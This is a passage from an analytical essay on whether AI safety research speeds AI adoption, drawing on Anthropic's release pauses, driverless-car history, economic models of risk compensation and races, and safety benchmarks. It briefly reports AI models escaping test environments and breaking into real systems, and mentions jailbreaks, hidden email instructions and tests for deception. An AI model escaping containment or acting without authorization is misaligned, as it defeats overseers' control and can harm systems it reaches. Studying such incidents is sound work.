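Developers also hold back releases. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps such as slowing or pausing some releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

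Anthropic's experience is some of the best evidence for the growth test. Classifiers that it considered good enough for Fable 5.2 in early November were not good enough for the next models, so the income from those models depended on improving the classifiers. Anthropic has staffed this work accordingly. It doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking in the month before Fable 5's launch. By the end of November it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

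Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A pause in releases, by contrast, delays public access for as long as the pause lasts.

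### Whether money or law set the dates

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to release Fable 5 in June. It had raised $65 billion in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The company also dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Semafor reports that it did so partly because it saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". One could therefore suspect that Anthropic picked a date and then declared its safeguards ready.

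Commercial pressure alone does not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from most paying customers on the day it sold them Fable 5. Fear of lawsuits might explain it, because a company that sold a hacking tool without safeguards could face claims from people harmed by it. But that fear would itself be a reason for safeguards to matter, since they could reduce the legal risk.

The exact release date is harder to explain. Anthropic sets the standard, judges whether it has met it, and earns revenue from the release if it has. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's old safety policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger level, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. Similarly, a company short of time could decide that its classifiers were good enough. Outside testing makes this harder, but the testers did not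 set the release date.

The prospect of selling to everyone probably gave Anthropic a reason to pay for the classifiers that made those sales possible. In the economists' terms, a more capable model raised the return to assurance. To find out how many of the nine weeks were spent waiting for safeguards, an outsider would need a standard written before the launch and the date and result of each test.

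Commercial motives are even harder to judge in the November pause. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the pause may have cost its investors nothing. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend. Investors may also have taken the news as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. If that works, a pause for safety is itself partly a commercial decision.

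### Cruise and Waymo

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

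Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe, and it also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the video officials first saw did not show the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not told officials what it showed. The regulator no longer trusted Cruise's evidence, so the company had a problem with assurance as well as reliability.

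To run driverless cars in California, a company had to certify that it had tested them and considered them safe, have a plan for dealing with the emergency services, and report collisions. It did not have to prove that they were safer than human drivers. Nationally, a driverless car that met ordinary vehicle standards needed no advance approval, though companies have had to report crashes since 2021. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, but that average did not protect the company after one serious crash that it explained badly.

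Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars to change their software and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. But the suspension gave competitors more than a year to move ahead.

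Waymo kept expanding, from about 10,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars. It has also published far more evidence than regulators demanded. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and the company put the reduction at about 90%.

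Those figures cannot show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because fatal crashes are too rare. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Companies can collect this evidence only by deploying driverless cars, so a regulator that insisted on it before allowing them would have kept them off the road.

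It is doubtful that Waymo's evidence caused its expansion. Its cars may have driven better than Cruise's, and Alphabet could afford larger losses for longer. Regulators have also been more lenient with Waymo's mistakes than with Cruise's. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times during one school year. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and kept operating. Regulators may have trusted Waymo's evidence more, but no child was hurt, so the case differs from Cruise's.

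"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI spreads slowly wherever errors can do serious harm. Driverless cars fit this argument. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and sixteen years later the fleet was smaller than the taxi fleet of many cities. But cars, depots and maps of each new city are also expensive, and that expense would have slowed Waymo even without safety concerns.

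Anthropic expanded access from a handful of organisations to the general public in nine weeks with the release of Fable 5, but this depended on safeguards that held back the most dangerous kinds of work. Programmers got the new model at once, while most biologists who asked about their own subject got the old one. Anthropic could release the model quickly because software could separate safety-critical uses from the rest, whereas a car company cannot separate the safety-critical parts of driving on a busy street.

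### Accidents that stop a technology

Besides allowing a release, safeguards may help a technology spread by preventing an accident that would make people stop using it. Suppose an accident would close a service for two years, and building a safeguard delays the launch by two months but cuts the chance of that accident from 20% to 5%. The safeguard prevents 3.6 months of closure on average, which is more than the delay. If the accident would also close five competing services, the safeguard prevents 21.6 months of closure across all six, but the company that pays for it has reason to count only its own 3.6.

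Accidents with driverless cars have mostly stopped only the company responsible. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the state suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. Waymo opened a paid service in the same state nine months after the crash. Waymo also kept operating after Cruise was suspended, and probably gained some customers as a result. Each company therefore bore much of the disruption caused by its own failures, which gave it a strong reason to prevent them.

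In the summer of 2026, models from several AI companies escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems. Axios reports that Anthropic halted some of its work, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped work altogether. These accidents did little known damage, so they are poor evidence of how governments would react to a disaster.

A serious accident might halt a larger share of the AI industry than of the driverless car industry, because AI models share weaknesses. Regulators could treat the fault in Cruise's software as Cruise's problem. But if a jailbreak that worked on every major model led to a destructive cyberattack, suspending one company would leave the same method usable on the others' models, so a government would have good reason to suspend them all.

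## Whether wider use cancels the gain in safety

A safeguard can make each use of an AI model less dangerous while increasing the number of uses. The classifiers on Fable 5 may have done both, because they let Anthropic sell a powerful model to the general public. Whether such a safeguard reduces harm overall depends on which effect is larger.

### Counting total harm

The expected harm from a system is

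*N* × *f* × *L*

where *N* is the number of uses, *f* is the failure rate per use and *L* is the average loss per failure. Suppose firms use an AI agent a million times a year and 1% of uses end in a harmful error, which makes 10,000 failures. Research then halves the rate to 0.5%. If uses rise to 1.5 million, there are 7,500 failures, but if they rise to 3 million, there are 15,000.

The number of failures stays the same if use is multiplied by the old failure rate divided by the new one. If research halves the rate, use has to double to produce as many failures as before. If it cuts the rate by 90%, use has to grow tenfold. Total harm returns to its original level with less growth in use if firms also give the agent more consequential work. For example, if the failure rate halves but the average loss per failure rises by half, use has to grow by only a third.

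In the experiments on labels, partial information about an AI's accuracy hardly changed how often people delegated to it, which suggests that use often grows by much less than the break-even amount. A release decision can increase use far more, as when Anthropic expanded access from a few selected organisations to the general public in nine weeks. So research that makes a release possible is more likely to raise the number of failures than research that reassures existing users.

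Wider use can leave people better off even if it causes more failures in total. Suppose each use of an AI agent is worth €2 before counting failures, and each failure costs €100. Research then cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and use grows from 1 million to 3 million. The net benefit rises from €1 million to €4.5 million, although the harm from failures also rises, from €1 million to €1.5 million. If each failure costs €1,000 instead, the net loss grows from €8 million to €9 million. The research saves €5 million on the original uses, but the 2 million extra uses lose €3 each on average. A firm that paid for its own failures would not use this agent at either failure rate, but it might if others bore most of the loss, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

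The calculation should also count the harm that the extra uses replace. Suppose the 2 million extra tasks used to go to people who got 0.8% of them wrong. Before the research, the agent made 10,000 errors and the people made 16,000. Afterwards the agent does all the work and makes 15,000 errors, so the total falls by 11,000 even though the agent's own errors rise by 5,000.

Rare failures are harder to deal with because research on common errors may not reduce them. Suppose one use in 10 million causes a loss of €5 million, in addition to the ordinary €100 failures. At a million uses a year, the expected harm is €1 million from ordinary failures and €500,000 from rare ones. If research halves the ordinary failure rate and use doubles, the harm from ordinary failures stays at €1 million, but the harm from rare ones rises to €1 million. With rare failures included, a 50% rise in use is enough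 to cancel the gain in safety, instead of a doubling. If use triples, the chance of at least one rare failure in a year rises from about 10% to 26%.

### Drivers, racing drivers and AI developers

Offsetting behaviour is extra use or risk-taking that follows a safety improvement and cancels part or all of its benefit. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the late 1960s, American rules required new cars to have devices such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths before the rules to predict deaths afterwards, and found that the actual numbers were no lower than predicted. The figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died and more non-fatal accidents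 happened, as one would expect if people drove less carefully. Peltzman's comparison between states did not show this pattern, and a forecast from past trends can easily be wrong by as much as the effect being measured.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), because American states had passed seat belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

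*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the evidence for a large offset is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). Many studies in other settings have found little or no offset. The essay warns that these studies could miss a slow response, since drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer. It still concludes that the offset is probably partial in most cases.

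The essay also explains why racing drivers might respond more than ordinary ones. In its model, an AI developer chooses a level of capability, *C*, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely it deploys it. With an amount *S* of safety research, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The developer values a catastrophe at zero and a good outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. As capability increases, the value of a good outcome rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*), and the chance of it falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer does best where these rates are equal, so it chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*.

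When *k* is zero, the developer exactly cancels out every safety improvement, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is always 37%. When *k* is positive, more safety research makes a catastrophe more likely, because a developer that would have built nothing now finds the risk worth taking. Once capability reaches a practical limit, more safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. The table sets *k* at 1 and the capability limit at 3.

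| Safety research (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Aviation has followed roughly this path. Few people would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements made flying popular, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly, whereas a racing driver can nearly always gain by going a little faster.

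So the size of the offset depends on how much people are holding back out of fear. A commenter on the essay doubted that AI developers were holding back much, in which case safety research would simply reduce risk. That doubt is harder to maintain now that Anthropic has restricted Mythos 5 and paused the general release of newer models. Better classifiers will probably bring those releases forward. The retailer with the clerk is also holding back, but the worst mistakes it risks are mistaken refunds.

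### Learning about harm before it is too late

A society that does not know whether a technology is dangerous may do well to adopt it slowly, even if nobody is reckless. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster happens at an unknown date, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer people wait without a disaster, the more confident they can be that none will happen.

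It is best for a sector to switch once its yearly gain is larger than

*µ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss if a disaster leaves the sector stuck)

where *µ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. If being stuck would cost a sector €100 million, it should switch only if it gains more than €500,000 a year. After 20 quiet years *µ* has fallen to about 8%, and a gain of about €210,000 is enough.

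A safety improvement can lower *µ* or *η*. The table applies the paper's formulas to an example in which the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt sooner than is best for society.

| Case | First sectors should switch after | All sectors should have switched after | Firms have all switched after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 years | 43 years | 31 years |
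| Danger half as likely (*µ* starts at 10%) | 12 years | 32 years | 21 years |
| Half the chance of being stuck (*η* = 25%) | 12 years | 34 years | 22 years |

Either improvement brings full adoption forward by about ten years, which can raise expected harm for a while. When the danger is half as likely, the expected damage from a disaster in year 30 is about twice as high, if society follows the best plan in both cases. By then 81% of sectors have switched instead of 29%, and the sectors that switch later are those where a disaster would do the most damage. Once every sector has switched in both cases, the expected damage is half as high. Society still gains overall, because it could have kept to the slower timetable but does better with the faster one. It isn't guaranteed to gain when firms choose the timetable, because they ignore part of the damage.

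In this model, a more capable technology should usually spread more slowly, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful and a short delay matters little compared with the very large benefits that come later. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say faster adoption may become the best choice if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. They also find that a uniform tax cannot make sectors adopt the technology in the right order if those that could harm society most expect little harm to themselves. A temporary ban on use in the most dangerous sectors may then work better.

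The model assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If people can learn by doing and can withdraw the AI afterwards, full adoption at once is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

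(1 + *v*) × *b* / (*d* + *v* × *b*)

where *v* is the weight on the second period. (The paper's statement of this result has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof gives a plus.)

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and *v* is 0.9, and that laboratory tests would reveal a real danger half the time. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which immediate full adoption is best.

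| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 25% | 25% |
| Through laboratory tests | 25% | 19% |
| Through use | 39% | 15% |

When people can withdraw the AI, learning by doing is a reason to start early, because early use shows whether to continue. When they cannot withdraw it, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious but can make pessimists bolder. Just above 15%, for instance, people who can learn from use should adopt only in part, which gives them some information and leaves less to regret. Just above 25%, people who expected to learn nothing would not adopt at all, but those who can learn from use should adopt in part to learn more.

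Different kinds of safety research therefore have different effects. Making AI easier to withdraw raises the limit under learning by doing from 15% to 39%, while cutting the damage by a quarter without making withdrawal possible raises it only to 21%. Better laboratory tests can delay adoption. If tests would reveal a real danger 90% of the time instead of 50%, the limit for AI that cannot be withdrawn falls from 19% to 16%, because the better test is worth waiting for. People would then adopt more confidently in the second period if the test found nothing.

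Gans suggests that measures to reduce harm could even slow adoption under learning by doing, because there is less to gain from discovering a smaller harm. This is true only when the motive to learn is considered alone. With a 30% chance of harm, cutting the damage from 4 to 3 reduces the value of learning from each unit of early use from 0.81 to 0.54. But it also reduces the expected direct harm from that use, and the total gain rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64.

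Which model fits AI depends on the system. Driverless car companies could learn about rare crashes only by driving, whereas Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 for everyone, so hosted models are close to the reversible case. A model whose weights anyone can download is close to the irreversible case, since its developer cannot recall the copies. Some harms to users may be irreversible even when the developer can withdraw the software.

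### Races and the safety tax

Competitors have a further reason to trade added safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which AI companies choose between the two. If every company learns of a breakthrough that makes AI systems cheaper to make safe, each could build the system it had planned at lower risk, or build a more powerful one that is as risky as before. A company that fears losing to a rival may build the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

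Companies cannot offset a safety improvement by building more powerful systems if more performance would be too expensive. In that case every safety improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most with careless companies, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can. With careful companies, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would increase total risk, because this happens in the model only under restrictive assumptions.

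The cost of making a system safe as well as powerful is known as the safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, represent it with a number, *θ*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power a developer spends on performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure the developer's productivity, and *α* and *β* measure how fast the results grow with computing power. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster, which would hurt everyone, are *s* to 1, where *s* is its level of safety.

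If *θ* is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1% unless the developer spends more on safety. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. It then gets four times as much computing power and divides it between performance and safety as before, so its performance doubles. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 93%. If *θ* is 1, it stays at 90%, and if *θ* is 2, it falls to 82%. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold, *α*/*β*, when identical competitors adjust their spending to each other. Cheaper computing power makes them safer only if *θ* is below that threshold.

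The safety tax can even be negative when only safe systems perform well enough to sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. If assurance is a co-invention for AI, the tax should be low or negative for the kind of safety that customers pay for. It may still be high for preventing disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

Who benefits from cheaper inputs also matters. A large enough discount for one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can increase the risk, even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals. This result depends on a fixed prize for winning. A developer that values capability for its own sake might spend the discount on capability instead of safety. The model's results come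 from checking many numerical cases and are not mathematical proofs.

### The climber argument

The most radical claim is that safety work on AI makes things worse even if everyone behaves sensibly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. It would be irresponsible to give it to her, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while one from higher up could kill her. The argument about AI has four premises:

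1. A safety failure will happen. By failure they mean something like an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If the premises are true, nobody should work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make them more dangerous over time.

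Optimists reject the first premise, and whether safety work reduces expected harm can depend on it. Suppose a failure today would do 2 units of harm, and safety work would delay it until it did 3. If failure is certain, the work adds 1 unit of harm. But if the work has a 40% chance of preventing the failure altogether, expected harm is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units, less than the 2 units from a failure today, so the work is worthwhile.

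Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes grow faster by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not show that a failure that kills thousands is certain. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved less than accuracy, which gives the first premise a little support, though the errors they measured were mostly about as serious as a wrong refund.

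People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. This targets the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation has the same weaknesses as prevention, and that it may also make the timing of failures less predictable. Less predictable timing can raise the average damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the years until failure. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but does (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units on average. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handholds which both help the climber and break her fall could be a good idea. Many AI safeguards are arguably of this kind, such as limits on what an agent can delete.

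Holists object that the first failure is the wrong thing to count, and they have three versions of this reply:

- A larger first failure may teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make each later climb worse too. The test escapes of summer 2026 also count against this reply, since they did little known damage and still led Anthropic to adopt new safeguards.
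- The benefits of AI may outweigh a disaster, much as extra uses can be worth more than the extra failures. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative when the disaster might be final.
- If the worst will happen anyway, it still makes sense to prevent smaller disasters. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this example but deny that an AI catastrophe is certain in the same way. They add that AI that seems safe attracts investment, which could bring the catastrophe forward.

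This last point comes close to the third premise, and release decisions provide some evidence about it. Anthropic's classifiers determined when the public could use a model that the company had already built. They probably encouraged further development by adding to the company's income. On the other hand, Anthropic has also delayed a training run, partly to improve security and alignment. Safety work of that kind makes AI less powerful at any given date than it would otherwise be. In a forum discussion of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that the argument overlooks pausing, the main safety measure proposed by some of the people most worried about AI. Another asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The conclusion follows almost directly from the third premise and the assumption that failure is certain, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence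 for those two.

### Careful developers and hidden problems

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Without regulation, developers can ignore safety research. The post argues that careful developers therefore adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones do not. Developers with more capable models attract more money and can use those models to improve faster, so the reckless ones pull ahead and build the most dangerous systems. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy so that all developers have to meet the same standards.

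The premise that careful developers fall behind is the weakest, as the post acknowledges. It lists possible objections, including that investors and business customers might prefer safer developers, and that reckless ones might suffer accidents that set them back. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's delays and restricted releases must have cost it some sales. But investors still valued the company very highly after it had restricted Mythos Preview, and Lifland expects its training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. So far caution does not seem to have left it far behind. The order to withdraw Fable 5 also shows that a government can impose a standard on a developer, although it applied to one company that was already fairly careful.

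In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) worries that safety research speeds up deployment. Company leaders and officials can see some problems, which Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to deploy a system until these are solved. Other problems are so obscure that leaders will deploy the system even if they remain unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. These resemble the rare failure that research on ordinary errors does not address, because their expected harm grows in proportion to use. Dai concludes that making obscure problems legible is more valuable than solving problems that are already legible, since leaders would then wait for a solution.

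One critic doubted that leaders wait for even visible problems to be fixed. The critic noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another was suspicious of any argument for leaving a real problem unsolved because of how other people might react. A third thought that practical work on visible problems may also help researchers make progress on hidden ones.

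Anthropic's pause in November supports Dai's assumption in at least one case, because the company was waiting for a solution to a problem it could see. Better classifiers would allow earlier release. Whether that does more harm than good depends on what else is wrong with the models, which the classifiers would not reveal.

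## Which reliability research speeds adoption, and who pays for it

A company that earns money from releases has more reason to pay for misuse classifiers, which let it release sooner, than for a test for hidden faults, which might only delay a release. To predict which research will speed adoption and which will be neglected by markets, it helps to ask whether the research benefits the user directly and whether it reduces harm to other people or tail risk (the risk of rare failures with very large losses).

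| Research | Does the user gain directly? | Does it reduce harm to others or tail risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ordinary errors | Yes | A little, where errors hurt the user's customers |
| Calibration | Yes | A little, for the same reason |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse safeguards | No, and false alarms are a cost | Yes |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Possibly |
| Tests for deception | Rarely | Yes, if the developer acts on the results |

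The retailer with the refund agent would pay for fewer errors, and for calibration good enough to show its clerk which refunds to check. Robustness to attack helps the retailer when a thief hides instructions in an email to get a refund. It helps customers when the hidden instructions tell the agent to send out their addresses.

Misuse safeguards are harder to classify. Research can speed adoption even if it doesn't help users, provided a seller or regulator makes release depend on it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

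Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A bank might use it to explain why a model refused a loan, and researchers hope to use it to find faults that ordinary tests miss. How much it speeds adoption depends on what it turns out to be good for. Tests for deception do little for the retailer. They check, for example, whether a model behaves worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

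### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a property improves anyway as models become more capable, separate research on it may change little. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks that measure such properties. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

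| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −28% to −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
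| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three fields) | −81% to −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first three rows are hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that the same was true of around half of safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The result in the last row is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more chemistry also knows more about chemical weapons.

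The calibration result depends on the formula. The table compares RMS calibration error with accuracy on a knowledge test. The correlation rises to 95.5% with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, as it did in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability scores.

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. This is sensible, but the correlations they report between capability and safety do not show that capability improves safety, because companies that can afford larger models can also afford more safety training.

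Later studies have found that safety benchmarks often disagree as well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Results on BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of bias, matched results on reasoning tests more closely than results on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model.

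A buyer who compares agents by a single safety score could be badly misled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five real models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks, but it labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Its good score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the harmful-task test gives a model credit for failing to finish a task, whatever the reason.

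Targeted research can still help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, found that training agents to behave safely reduced their vulnerability much more than gains in general capability would predict.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety research to become part of a commercial product. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

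Christiano argues that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails, and that many harder proposals for controlling AI use the same parts. He also thinks RLHF mattered little to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. In his view, avoiding RLHF would only have hidden how capable the models were, making progress come later and more abruptly.

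A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which relatively few people used, and ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to a free, convenient chat window and a better underlying model than to RLHF.

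Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by $10 billion, once it was clear that the critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes the increase 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that highly capable AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Both figures are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF would be smaller if the chat window mattered too.

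Two comparisons might isolate the effect of RLHF, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on written examples and highly rated answers, and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them, and commenters pointed out that OpenAI may also have changed the data. The critic's other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies and which the critic called "economically unviable". If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, that would suggest the method mattered a lot commercially, but the claim that it did so was a guess.

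Christiano also says that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. One commenter objected that, if so, the safety benefits would also have arrived anyway. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is fair, but timing matters equally for the commercial effect.

The history fits Bresnahan's formula for inventions that are worth little until something else exists. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers considered training on human judgements impractical. Companies had no chatbots to sell yet, so one seeking only profit had little reason to try it. Researchers worried about safety had a different reason, and they may have developed a co-invention some years before the market would have paid for it.

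### When the checker becomes the teacher

RLHF needs people to judge answers, but for some tasks a computer can judge them. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

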